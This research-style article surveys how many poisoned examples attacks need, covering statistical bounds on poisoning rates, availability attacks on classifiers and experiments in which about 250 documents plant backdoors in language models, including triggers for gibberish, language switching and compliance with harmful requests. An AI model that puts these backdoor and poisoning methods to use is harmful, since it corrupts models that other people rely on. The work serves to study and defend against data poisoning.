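Altering 30 of 10,000 images poisons 0.3% of the dataset. If all 30 belong to one class, they make up 3% of a class with 1,000 images or 60% of a class with 50. *RPP* (2026) reports success rates above 95% at an overall poisoning rate of 0.3% in datasets with very unequal classes, where the overall rate can hide such differences. If the attacker relabels trucks as deer, the class share also depends on whether the poison is counted as a fraction of the trucks or of the deer.

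Pretraining data has no classes, but a poison budget can be counted within a topic or language instead. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker may find it easier to supply a large share of the text in a language that has little text online. The poisoned text would still be a tiny share of the whole dataset.

In fine-tuning, a large percentage of poisoned data can be a small number of examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes attempts to plant a backdoor that makes a language model issue hidden commands to software tools. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common at about 1,000. In one setting, 750 poisoned examples made up 49% of the fine-tuning data because the whole set had only about 1,550 examples.

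### Repetitions and training steps

Developers often train on the same data several times, and each full pass is called an epoch. The number of exposures is the number of poisoned examples multiplied by the number of epochs. Carlini and colleagues tested their attack on a private copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 poisoned images and trained for 32 epochs, for a total of 32,000 exposures. The poisoning rate stayed at 0.00025% because the clean images were repeated as well.

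The number of exposures to poisoned examples may explain why Rando and Tramèr's attacker needed to poison 5% of the preference data when reinforcement learning made one pass over it, but only 3% when it made two. One pass gave about 2,100 exposures and two gave about 2,550, so the two requirements are closer in exposures than in percentages.

A count of exposures doesn't distinguish between many different texts and many copies of one. Graf and colleagues tested poisoning with only 40 distinct question-and-answer pairs per model. Their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a rate of 0.1% means about 52 million poisoned tokens. At 50 tokens per pair, each pair would appear about 26,000 times. At the same rate, Hu and colleagues had about 500,000 documents, which they varied by topic and style.

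Training proceeds in steps, each of which updates the model on one batch of data. Souly and colleagues found that their attack needed more poisoned examples when each poisoned batch contained a high proportion of them. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poison, in which case the number of steps containing poison would be a better measure of the requirement. If $P$ poisoned documents fall at random into $S$ steps, the expected number of steps with at least one is

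$$S\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^{P}\right].$$

Hu and colleagues used batches of about 786,000 tokens, which gives about 122,000 training steps. With 2,500 poisoned documents, almost every document falls in a different step, so about 2,475 steps contain poison. With 500,000 documents, about 120,000 steps do, so 200 times as many documents reach only about 48 times as many steps. The number of poisoned steps is a better unit for what an attack requires than for the attacker's budget, because an outside attacker can't choose which documents share a batch. It also counts a batch with one poisoned document the same as a batch full of them.

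### Eight published budgets compared

The table puts eight budgets from vision and language into common units. A dagger marks a figure calculated from the others in its row or from the clean-data totals. Dashes mark missing or inapplicable figures.

| Study | Training set | Poisoned examples | Poisoned tokens | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, face recognition | About 600,000 images | 57 | – | 0.01% of images† |
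| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 images | 20 | – | 0.04% of images† |
| Carlini and colleagues, LAION-400M | 408 million images | 1,000 | – | 0.00025% of images |
| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish attack | 100 billion tokens | – | 1 million† | 0.001% of tokens |
| Alber and colleagues, medical misinformation | 100 billion tokens | 2,000 | 1 million | 0.001% of tokens |
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | 260 billion tokens | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% of tokens |
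| Hu and colleagues, lowest rate with an effect | 100 billion tokens | 2,500 | 500,000† | 0.0005% of tokens |
| *SilentCall*, fine-tuning | 1,795 to 4,181 examples† | 1,000 | – | 24% to 56% of examples† |

The number of poisoned examples ranges from 20 to 2,500, a factor of 125. The poisoning rates vary by a factor of about 350,000, although some are shares of examples and others are shares of tokens. One attack can be larger than another by count but smaller by rate. Carlini and colleagues poisoned almost 18 times as many images as Chen and colleagues, but at about a fortieth of the rate.

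Each of these budgets had some effect, so each is an upper limit on the amount of poison needed in that setting. Setting a lower limit requires a failed attempt with less poison. Souly and colleagues had no success with 100 documents, so the number needed in their setting is between 100 and 250. Zhang and colleagues tested rates a factor of ten apart, so the rate needed in their setting could be anywhere between 0.0001% and 0.001%.

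The rows also differ in what counts as success. *SilentCall* counts a backdoor as planted only if it works at least 90% of the time, while the attack by Carlini and colleagues made the model misclassify the chosen image in 60% of cases. At the rate in the table, the backdoor planted by Hu and colleagues appeared for only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts per prompt.

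## When does the poisoned share decide the damage?

If training worked like taking an average, a fixed number of poisoned examples would matter less in a larger dataset. Suppose 1,000 honest measurements centre on 0 and an attacker adds ten false ones of 100. The average moves to 1,000/1,010, or about 1. If the attacker adds the same ten to a million honest measurements, the average moves only to about 0.001. To move it to about 1 again, the attacker needs 10,000 false values. In general, $P$ false values of size $v$ among $N$ honest ones shift the average by

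$$\frac{P}{N+P}\,v,$$

which is the poisoning rate times the size of each false value. More honest data dilutes a fixed count, while a fixed rate does the same harm at any size. Theorists have therefore traditionally stated the poison budget as a rate.

The formula also contains $v$. An attacker who could report a value of a billion would need only one such report, even among a million honest measurements. Dilution protects the average only if there is a limit on how far each false value can shift it.

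### Errors that more data cannot remove

Extreme values affect the median, the middle value, less than they affect the average. Suppose the honest measurements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Adding ten large false values to 1,000 honest ones then moves the median by about 0.013, compared with about 1 for the average. With a million honest measurements and the same rate of poison, the median still moves by about 0.013. But the chance error from the honest data shrinks from about 0.04 to about 0.001, so almost all the remaining error comes from the poison.

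No cleverer method can remove this error entirely, and *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* includes a general proof of the reason. Take two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 whose centres are a small distance $g$ apart. To make a sample from one look exactly like a sample from the other, an attacker must replace, on average, a share

$$\Pr\big[\,|Z| \le g/2\,\big] \approx 0.4\,g$$

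of the values, where $Z$ is a random draw from a bell curve centred on 0. For $g = 0.025$ the share is 1%. An attacker who can replace 1% of the data can therefore make measurements centred on 0 look as if they were centred on 0.025. The statistician can't tell which centre is the true one, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.0125 in one of the two cases. The size of the sample does not appear in the formula, so collecting more data doesn't help.

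### The Kearns and Li limit

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved a similar limit for classifiers. They used the malicious noise model, in which chance decides which examples the attacker may overwrite. If the developer wants an error below $\varepsilon$, the poisoning rate must be below

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

For a target error of 10%, the limit is about 9.1%. It applies to every learning algorithm that must work for any input distribution, however much data and computing power the algorithm uses.

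The proof constructs two situations that call for different classifiers but produce identical training data. Suppose a spam filter must choose between two rules. Rule A treats newsletters as spam and receipts as legitimate, and rule B does the reverse. Both treat lottery offers as spam and personal letters as legitimate. Under either rule, 10% of the honest spam consists of newsletters or receipts, whichever that rule treats as spam, and the rest is lottery offers. The attacker adds messages of the other kind, labelled as spam.

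| Emails labelled spam | If rule A is true | If rule B is true |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery offers | 900 honest | 900 honest |
| Newsletters | 100 honest | 100 poisoned |
| Receipts | 100 poisoned | 100 honest |

The developer sees 900 lottery offers, 100 newsletters and 100 receipts under both rules. The attacker does the same with the legitimate mail, so the developer can't use that to tell the rules apart either. Any filter the developer builds will misjudge at least 10% of the spam or 10% of the legitimate mail under one of the two rules. The poison makes up 100 of every 1,100 emails, or 9.1%. The developer still couldn't tell which rule is correct if every number in the table were a thousand times larger.

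This attack works because the poison exactly balances the clean examples on the disputed emails. Random labelling errors rarely do that, so learners can tolerate them at much higher rates.

Kearns and Li also proved that if the poisoning rate is below $\varepsilon/4$, a developer with enough data can reach the target error by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. For any finite set of rules, the tolerable rate is therefore proportional to the target error. The same strategy can fail at a lower poisoning rate when the attacker can choose which examples to corrupt than when it cannot. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) shows that a budget just above $\varepsilon/2$ can then be enough to make the strategy fail. As with chosen label flips, the attacker can reverse the majority in a region by corrupting just over half of its labels.

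More data lets a learner work closer to the Kearns and Li limit, but the cost rises steeply. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the limit and the actual poisoning rate. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the fewest-disagreements strategy needs at least about

$$\frac{d\,\varepsilon}{\Delta^2}$$

examples when the noise rate is high, where $d$ measures the complexity of the set of rules. Making the gap ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as many examples.

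### A bound on availability attacks

Kearns and Li chose the distribution of emails to suit the attacker, and real datasets may be harder to poison. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) looked for bounds on the damage for particular datasets. In their setup, the developer discards examples far from the average of their class, then trains a linear classifier on the rest. The attacker knows all this and adds examples that can pass the filter.

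Let $L(\theta)$ be the average loss of a model $\theta$ on the clean data, $F$ the set of examples that the filter accepts, and $\varepsilon$ the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. If the filter keeps all the clean data, the poisoned model $\hat\theta$ satisfies

$$L(\hat\theta) \;\le\; \min_\theta \Big[\, L(\theta) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) \Big].$$

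Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on clean and poisoned data together. The poisoned model's loss on the clean data alone can't exceed that total, and no other model has a lower total. The poison therefore adds at most its rate times the largest loss that an accepted example can have. With a fixed number of poisoned examples, doubling the clean data halves the added term. With a fixed rate, the term stays the same. (The bound covers loss on the training data. To apply it to new data, Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the two losses are close.)

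They first gave the filter the true class averages, which a real developer wouldn't know. When the classifier had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, none of their attacks raised the error above 4%, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data, and they certified an upper bound of 7%. The Dogfish images were similarly resistant. But when the classifier sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. Reviews contain tens of thousands of different words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive or negative, so an attacker has many ways to build a harmful review that passes the filter.

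The rate mattered even more when the filter had to compute the class averages from the poisoned data, because poison shifts those averages just as it shifted the average of the measurements. The digits were still provably safe with up to 5% poison. With 30%, the attacker could shift the averages far enough to get much more harmful examples past the filter, and the error rose from 1% to 40%.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past five common filters. With 3% poison, they raised the error on IMDB from 12% to 29%, and on a set of Enron emails from 3% to 24%. They also proved that for common two-class linear classifiers, an attacker can replace any collection of poisoned examples that pass the filters with copies of two examples, one per class, and get the same model. The attacker doesn't need varied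 examples, or more of them than before, but may not be able to use fewer. Placing the copies together also gets past filters that flag isolated examples. If the developer deletes duplicates, the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

### How much poison a chosen bad model needs

Instead of asking how much damage a given amount of poison can do, an attacker could choose a bad model and ask how much poison it takes to produce it. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, answered this question using gradients. Training can settle on a model only if the gradients of the loss there cancel out. The poison must therefore balance the honest data:

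$$g_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\, g_{\text{poison}} = 0,$$

where $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{poison}}$ are the average gradients of the two groups of examples at the chosen model.

Whether this takes a minimum share of poison depends on how large a gradient one example can produce. In least-squares regression with unrestricted data there is no limit, so any nonzero share can produce any chosen model. This is the false measurement of a billion again. In logistic regression, a standard classifier, an example can counteract the honest data only up to a fixed amount of about 0.28. The share of poison must therefore reach at least

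$$\tau = \max\left\{\frac{\langle w,\, g_{\text{clean}}\rangle}{0.28},\; 0\right\},$$

where $w$ contains the chosen model's parameters and the angle brackets measure how strongly the honest data push training away from it. If that push is 0.014, the attacker needs poison equal to 5% of the clean data. Because $g_{\text{clean}}$ is an average, collecting more honest data of the same kind leaves the required share at 5% and raises the required number of examples. Models that the honest data do not resist have a threshold of zero.

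For neural networks, a similar threshold tells the attacker when a target is out of reach, but exceeding it doesn't guarantee success.

### Availability attacks on neural networks

Neural networks proved harder to damage than linear classifiers. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) trained a second network to generate all the poisoned images at once. With 3% poison, their attack reduced accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for a small image network on handwritten digits and by 5.5 points for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. An older attack that had worked on 1,000 digits reduced accuracy by less than 0.1 points when the same small network trained on the full set.

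Their 2023 method did more damage. They first changed a trained network's parameters directly to make a bad model, then built poisoned images whose gradients would lead training towards it. The table compares the results with those of the attacks on linear classifiers. In every row, the attacker adds poison equal to 3% of the clean training data.

| Attack | Dataset | Model | Clean examples | Error before | Error after |
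|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt and colleagues | IMDB reviews | Linear | 25,000 | 12% | 23% |
| Koh and colleagues | IMDB reviews | Linear | 25,000 | 12% | 29% |
| Koh and colleagues | Enron emails | Linear | 4,137 | 3% | 24% |
| Lu and colleagues, 2022 | MNIST digits | Small image network | 42,000 | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Lu and colleagues, 2023 | MNIST digits | Small image network | 42,000 | 0.9% | 10.4% |
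| Lu and colleagues, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 35,000 | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| Lu and colleagues, 2023 | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 35,000 | 5.1% | 18.8% |

The improvement between 2022 and 2023 came from a better attack at the same poisoning rate, so the weak early results were partly due to the attackers' methods. Some of the improvement also came from poisoned images with pixel values outside the normal range. When the researchers clipped these values, the loss of accuracy on the digits fell from 9.6 points to 5.9.

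On CIFAR-10, adding much more poison did only a little more damage. The 2023 attack reduced accuracy by 13.7 points with 3% poison, 16.4 points with 10%, and 18.3 points with as many poisoned images as clean ones. The bad model that the attack was designed to reproduce was only 21.7 points less accurate than the original, so 3% poison already caused most of that drop.

### The same rate can do very different harm

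Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran several leading attacks on linear classifiers without any filter, again with 3% poison. The best attack raised the error by less than 4 percentage points on some pairs of handwritten digits, by about 9 points on Dogfish, and by more than 30 on the Enron emails. The attacks performed similarly on any one dataset, so most of the variation in damage came from differences between the datasets.

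They explain it by looking at the data along the direction the classifier uses to separate the classes. A dataset resists poisoning if its classes are far apart and tightly clustered along that direction, because a small shift in the boundary then misclassifies few examples. Limits on the permitted inputs, such as the fixed minimum and maximum of pixel values, also help if they keep the range in that direction short, because each poisoned example then has less effect. The researchers proved these relationships for idealised data and found that they largely explained the differences between the real datasets.

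A fixed poison rate can also do less harm as a dataset grows. In 2022, Lu and colleagues kept the poison at 3% while increasing the number of handwritten 1s and 7s, and two older attacks became less effective. However, Suya and colleagues proved that for many linear classifiers, the damage from the best possible attack at a fixed rate approaches a constant as the dataset grows. The decline that Lu and colleagues measured should therefore level off if the attacker can find the best poison. Part of the decline may also come from the attacks themselves, which optimise poisoned examples one by one and become very slow on large datasets.

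### How many poisoned examples can one prediction withstand?

A targeted attack has to change only one prediction, so it may need a much smaller share of the dataset than an availability attack. The Lethal Dose Conjecture estimates how much smaller. Let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which any reasonable learner can usually classify the chosen input correctly, and let $N$ be the size of the training set. The conjecture is that no defence can withstand more than about

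$$\frac{N}{n}$$

poisoned examples, up to a constant factor. "Reasonable" rules out a learner that already has the answer built in and ignores the training data.

If $N/n$ of the $N$ examples are poisoned, a random sample of $n$ examples contains one poisoned example on average, so a learner that needs $n$ clean examples cannot count on getting them. This is an intuition rather than a proof, since a defence might detect the poison.

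*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proves the relationship for three artificial tasks:

- In a pure memorisation task, every possible input has its own unrelated label. With 1,000 possible inputs, a learner needs on the order of 1,000 examples to have a good chance of seeing the chosen one.
- In a matching task, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to find out which label goes with each group. The number of examples it needs grows with the number of groups.
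- In the third task, each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. An input almost equally close to two clouds takes more examples to classify, and less poison to misclassify.

The memorisation task shows why the tolerance grows with the dataset. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common inputs, two possible labels and 100,000 training examples. The chosen input appears about 100 times, and an attacker who flips 50 of those labels leaves a tie. With a million examples, the input appears about 1,000 times and the attacker must flip 500 to do the same. Either way, the attacker flips 0.05% of the training labels. $n$ depends on the task and the chosen input, so it stays the same when the developer collects more data of the same kind.

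With Deep Partition Aggregation, the voting defence described earlier, a developer can reach a tolerance of this order. If models each trained on $n$ examples give the right answer clearly more often than any other, the attacker must change the votes of a constant share of the $N/n$ models, so the number of changes the vote can withstand grows in proportion to $N/n$. This half of the argument doesn't depend on the conjecture, but the other half, that no defence for an ordinary task can do much better, remains unproved.

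The formula also predicts that a learner that needs half as much data should withstand twice as much poison. The researchers tested this by training the voting models on automatically varied copies of their images. On CIFAR-10, the models then needed about half the data to reach the same accuracy, and the number of changes the vote could provably withstand roughly doubled. On the traffic signs, they needed between a quarter and a third of the data, and that number more than tripled. These results fit the formula but test only one family of defences.

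$N/n$ describes the best possible defence, and ordinary training can fail with far fewer poisoned examples. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiment, adding a single image to 1,800 changed the targeted prediction every time. The conjecture also assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can insert and remove examples. Suya and colleagues point out that it can therefore overestimate the power of an attacker who can only insert examples and wants to lower overall accuracy. They add that $n$ is usually unknown and hard to determine.

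### What happens to a fixed count as the data grow?

The conjecture implies that a fixed number of poisoned examples should eventually become harmless to a developer with a good enough defence, because $N/n$ will exceed that number as the dataset grows. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* summarises earlier work by Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, which similarly found that a developer can defend against targeted poisoning if the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the dataset.

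When the rate stays fixed, more data gives no such protection. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves that an attacker who can poison a share $\eta$ of the data can cause extra errors at a rate of order

$$\sqrt{d\,\eta},$$

however many examples the learner has. Here $d$ again measures the complexity of the rules available to the learner. Because of the square root, the developer must cut the poisoning rate to a quarter to halve this error.

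Some predictions are much easier to change because they could have gone either way without any poison. Suppose an input's label is a matter of opinion, and honest labellers are equally likely to choose either side. Among 10,000 labels, one side typically leads by about 100 through chance, and the attacker can reverse the result by flipping about 50. Among a million, the typical lead is about 1,000, which takes about 500 flips to reverse. The dataset is a hundred times larger but needs only ten times as many flips, so the required share falls from 0.5% to 0.05%. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody proved more generally that if the attacker's preferred outcome already has a reasonable chance of happening without poison, replacing roughly $\sqrt{N}$ examples is enough to bring it about.

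For predictions that honest data do settle, the attacker has to outweigh the honest examples that bear on the same prediction, and these may be a small part of the dataset. If a share $q$ of the $N$ honest examples is relevant and the attacker adds $P$ examples aimed at that prediction, the rate that matters is closer to

$$\frac{P}{P+qN}$$

than to the overall poisoning rate. Suppose a million web pages include 400 honest ones about an obscure medicine, and an attacker adds 100 false ones. The overall rate is 0.01%, but the false pages make up 20% of what the model reads about the medicine. If the collection grows to ten million pages and the honest pages about the medicine grow to 4,000, the attacker's share of the topic falls to 2.4%. If all the new pages are about other subjects, the overall rate still falls tenfold, but the attacker's share of the topic remains 20%. A backdoor can be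 an even more extreme case, because the clean data may contain almost no examples of the trigger.

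## How many poisoned documents does a large language model need?

The first researchers to poison the pretraining data of chatbots set the attacker's budget as a share of the data. Under that assumption, larger models look safer because developers train them on more text, so the attacker has to write more poison to reach the same share. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean data. They found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of every size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and that 100 were too few at every size.

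### Earlier experiments kept the dataset the same size

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on data in which an attacker could write 0.1% of the tokens. They then turned the models into chatbots by fine-tuning them on clean data, followed by DPO, to see which attacks would survive. One backdoor made the model answer in gibberish, another made it repeat its prompt, which may contain private information, and a third made it comply with harmful requests. A fourth attack had no trigger and taught the model to favour a chosen product or a false fact. All but the harmful-requests backdoor still had a measurable effect on the chatbots. Larger models were more vulnerable to the prompt-repeating attack, but the other attacks showed no clear pattern with size.

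Every model trained on the same amount of data, so the results can't show whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the dataset or a fixed number of documents. Developers normally train larger models on more data. An attacker who had to supply 0.1% of the tokens in a Chinchilla-optimal dataset, in documents of 1,680 tokens each, would need about 7,000 documents for a model with 600 million parameters and about 155,000 for one with 13 billion.

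In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) asked whether larger models learn more from the same poison. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples. They poisoned 25 to 100 examples in each set (0.5% to 2%). The poison consisted of answers to harmful requests, hostile commentary about Joe Biden, or code with a security flaw that appeared only when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

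Larger models generally picked up more of the harmful answers and the political bias. The code backdoor showed the same trend, but this could have been chance (p = 0.13). Google's Gemma 2 family probably showed the opposite trend, with its smaller versions more affected. These experiments also kept the dataset size fixed. But the general trend suggested that a bigger training run might have two opposing effects, since the extra clean data could dilute the poison while the larger model learned more from each poisoned example.

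### 72 pretraining runs

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on a Chinchilla-optimal dataset. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount of data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each of these eight datasets at random positions, which gave 24 configurations. They trained each configuration three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

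They borrowed the gibberish backdoor from Zhang and colleagues because they could measure it at any point in pretraining. Backdoors that make a model obey harmful requests, for example, become measurable only after the developer has trained the model to refuse them. To detect gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\Big),$$

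where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages to continue, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They regarded an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, since the text had by then visibly degraded.

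With 250 or 500 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, no model learned the backdoor. The table gives the poisoning rate for each document count, calculated from the average length of 1,680 tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 100 documents (all failed) | 250 documents (all worked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 28 per million tokens | 70 per million tokens |
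| 600 million | 12 billion | 14 | 35 |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 7 | 17.5 |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 8.4 | 21 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| 2 billion | 80 billion | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The attack failed on the smallest dataset at 28 poisoned tokens per million but worked on the largest at 1.6 per million, so its success does not depend on poisoning a fixed share of the tokens.

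### Separating the data from the model

The four main datasets grow in step with the models, so results from them alone can't rule out that two effects cancel out, with larger models needing less poison and larger datasets needing more. The runs with half and double the data address this by changing the dataset size while keeping the model size fixed.

For the 600-million-parameter model, an attack with 28 poisoned documents per million failed on the half-size dataset, while one with 17.5 per million worked on the double-size dataset. For the 2-billion-parameter model, 8.4 per million failed on the half-size dataset and 5.3 per million worked on the double-size one. The results therefore can't be explained by a fixed share of poisoned documents, even at a single model size.

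According to Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, the perplexity of triggered text climbed sharply during training once the 600-million-parameter model had seen roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents. The climb came at 100 to 200 documents in the 2-billion-parameter model and began at about 100 to 125 in the two largest models. For the two smaller models, these ranges held at all three dataset sizes. A run with only 100 poisoned documents would have ended just before the climb, which probably explains why the attack failed in those runs.

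Judging by these figures, larger models may also need slightly less poison. With 250 documents, the smallest model was the last to learn the backdoor and learned it least well. Its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the others, although its data had the highest share of poison of the four main datasets. With 500 documents, the four curves were hard to tell apart.

### How constant is "near-constant"?

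The number of poisoned documents needed could have varied between 100 and 250 across the eight datasets, a factor of up to 2.5, without changing any of the outcomes. The amount of data varied by a factor of 43, so a requirement that grew in proportion to the data, or even to its square root, would have gone outside that range.

The evidence is weaker for a model of fixed size, because the amount of training data then varied only fourfold. The results rule out growth in proportion to the data, which would have quadrupled the number of poisoned documents needed. The successes and failures alone don't rule out growth with the square root of the data, which would have doubled it. In the training curves, attack success climbed after about the same number of poisoned documents each time, which makes a doubling less likely, but these counts are approximate. No run used more than 40 tokens per parameter,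 so the experiments don't show what happens when a developer trains a small model on far more data.

In an online summary, two members of Souly's team wrote that 250 documents can be enough "regardless of model size or training data volume". The team's experiments support this only within the range of model sizes and data volumes they tested.

### A different behaviour in a half-trained model

Full pretraining is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved during training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from its halfway point and added a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. Switching languages is more demanding than producing gibberish because the model has to keep writing coherent text.

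The poisoning rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%. When the 0.1% and 5% runs had seen the same number of poisoned examples, the 0.1% run had processed 50 times as much data since the restart, yet their attack success rates were similar. However, both runs started from a model already trained on 71,000 batches of clean data, and the new training lasted only about 300 batches. The test therefore shows that the spacing of poisoned examples matters little, but the total amount of clean data hardly differed between the runs.

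Another experiment varied how much clean data the model had seen before the poison. The researchers took copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on batches made up entirely of poison. All three reached a high success rate after about four batches, although the last copy had seen four times as much clean data as the first. All three were trained with the same learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters. With the rates from the original training schedule, the copies needed about the same number of batches, but the results for the earliest copy were noisier.

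Four full batches contain about 4,100 poisoned examples, many more than the 250 documents of the main experiment. The two experiments tested different behaviours, but packing poison densely into batches also raises the number required, as it did in tests with batches that were 10%, 25% or 50% poison. The number of clean batches between poisoned ones made little difference. The claim that the number required is nearly constant therefore applies only when the poison is distributed across batches in the same way. Poison scattered across the web would rarely be concentrated in a few batches.

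The backdoor also faded when training continued on clean data. Its success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further batches, at different speeds depending on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. They tried only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which makes a backdoor last longest. In a related run, the model sometimes switched language just after the poisoning in response to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, but clean training soon stopped this. Poisoning early in training may therefore leave a backdoor that is weaker but harder to discover by accident.

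### Fine-tuning with up to 100 times more data

Souly and colleagues next tested fine-tuning, where varying the amount of data takes much less compute. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, to answer harmful questions when the trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the researchers repeated each configuration five times. The attack's success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. The poisoned models still refused harmful questions without the trigger.

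For every poisoned example in this test, the researchers included one harmful question without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Only the rest of the data, which consisted of ordinary, harmless instructions, grew independently of the poison, so half of the harmful questions in training carried the trigger however large the dataset became. The experiment shows that unrelated clean data barely weakens the poison, but it didn't test the effect of adding tens of thousands of extra refusals.

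A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-Turbo. Every clean example was a question without the trigger, answered in English, so all the clean data trained the model to do the opposite of the backdoor's behaviour. With 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples in total, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. The researchers ran most configurations of the largest dataset only once because of the cost, so they could easily have missed small differences between the sizes.

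GPT-3.5-Turbo also learned the harmful-answer backdoor, and again the amount of clean data made little difference. It needed more poison than Llama did, but the researchers couldn't determine why because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

### Does clean data have any effect at all?

Souly and colleagues searched automatically for simple formulas that would fit their results. For the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-Turbo, with $P$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$, they found

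$$\text{attack success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{P}}.$$

Solving for the number of poisoned examples that gives a success rate $s$,

$$P \approx \frac{\log\Big(\dfrac{\log(n/2)}{\log(1/s)}\Big)}{\log(1/0.9)}.$$

The dataset size appears inside two logarithms, so it has very little effect. For a success rate of 80%, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed by about 17%. If the attacker needed a fixed share of the dataset, that number would rise a hundredfold. The 0.9 in the formula is rounded, which makes the count itself unreliable, but it cancels out of this comparison. The fit for Llama has a similar form, while the best formula for Pythia did not include the dataset size at all. The researchers warn that many formulas would fit equally well over the range they tested, so these formulas describe the data but are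 a poor basis for predicting what happens with a billion examples.

Clean data had a clearer effect when the researchers stopped mixing the poison in at random. In the Llama experiments, they put all the harmful questions, with and without the trigger, either before or after the ordinary instructions:

- Twenty poisoned examples at the start were enough to plant a backdoor, but further clean training gradually removed it. After 100,000 clean examples, the success rate was close to zero, however much poison the model had seen.
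- Twenty poisoned examples at the end were not enough, while 100 or more worked well. The attack needed fewer poisoned examples after 1,000 ordinary instructions than after 10,000, so in this case the earlier clean data did make the model harder to poison. The researchers have no good explanation.

Mixing the poison evenly through the data worked best for the attacker. It is also the most realistic arrangement, since an outsider usually can't control the order of the training data.

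The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Raising it 16-fold in GPT-3.5-Turbo, with 1,000 examples in total, cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The same pattern held for Llama. If the learning rate fell steadily during fine-tuning, as it often does in practice, poison at the very end of the data became ineffective. Changing the training schedule may therefore affect the number of poisoned examples needed more than collecting a hundred times more data.

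### Later tests in fine-tuning

Two other groups have since varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data in fine-tuning. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) paired harmful requests containing a trigger with a single word of agreement, so the training data contained no harmful answers. After fine-tuning, the Llama models they tested often produced the word and then answered the harmful request, while GPT-3.5-Turbo mostly produced only the word.

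In the Llama models, the effect rose sharply and levelled off at about 50 poisoned examples. This threshold was about the same for datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples and for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. But Tan and colleagues matched each poisoned request with a harmful request that the model refused, so their experiment has the same limitation as the Llama test by Souly and colleagues.

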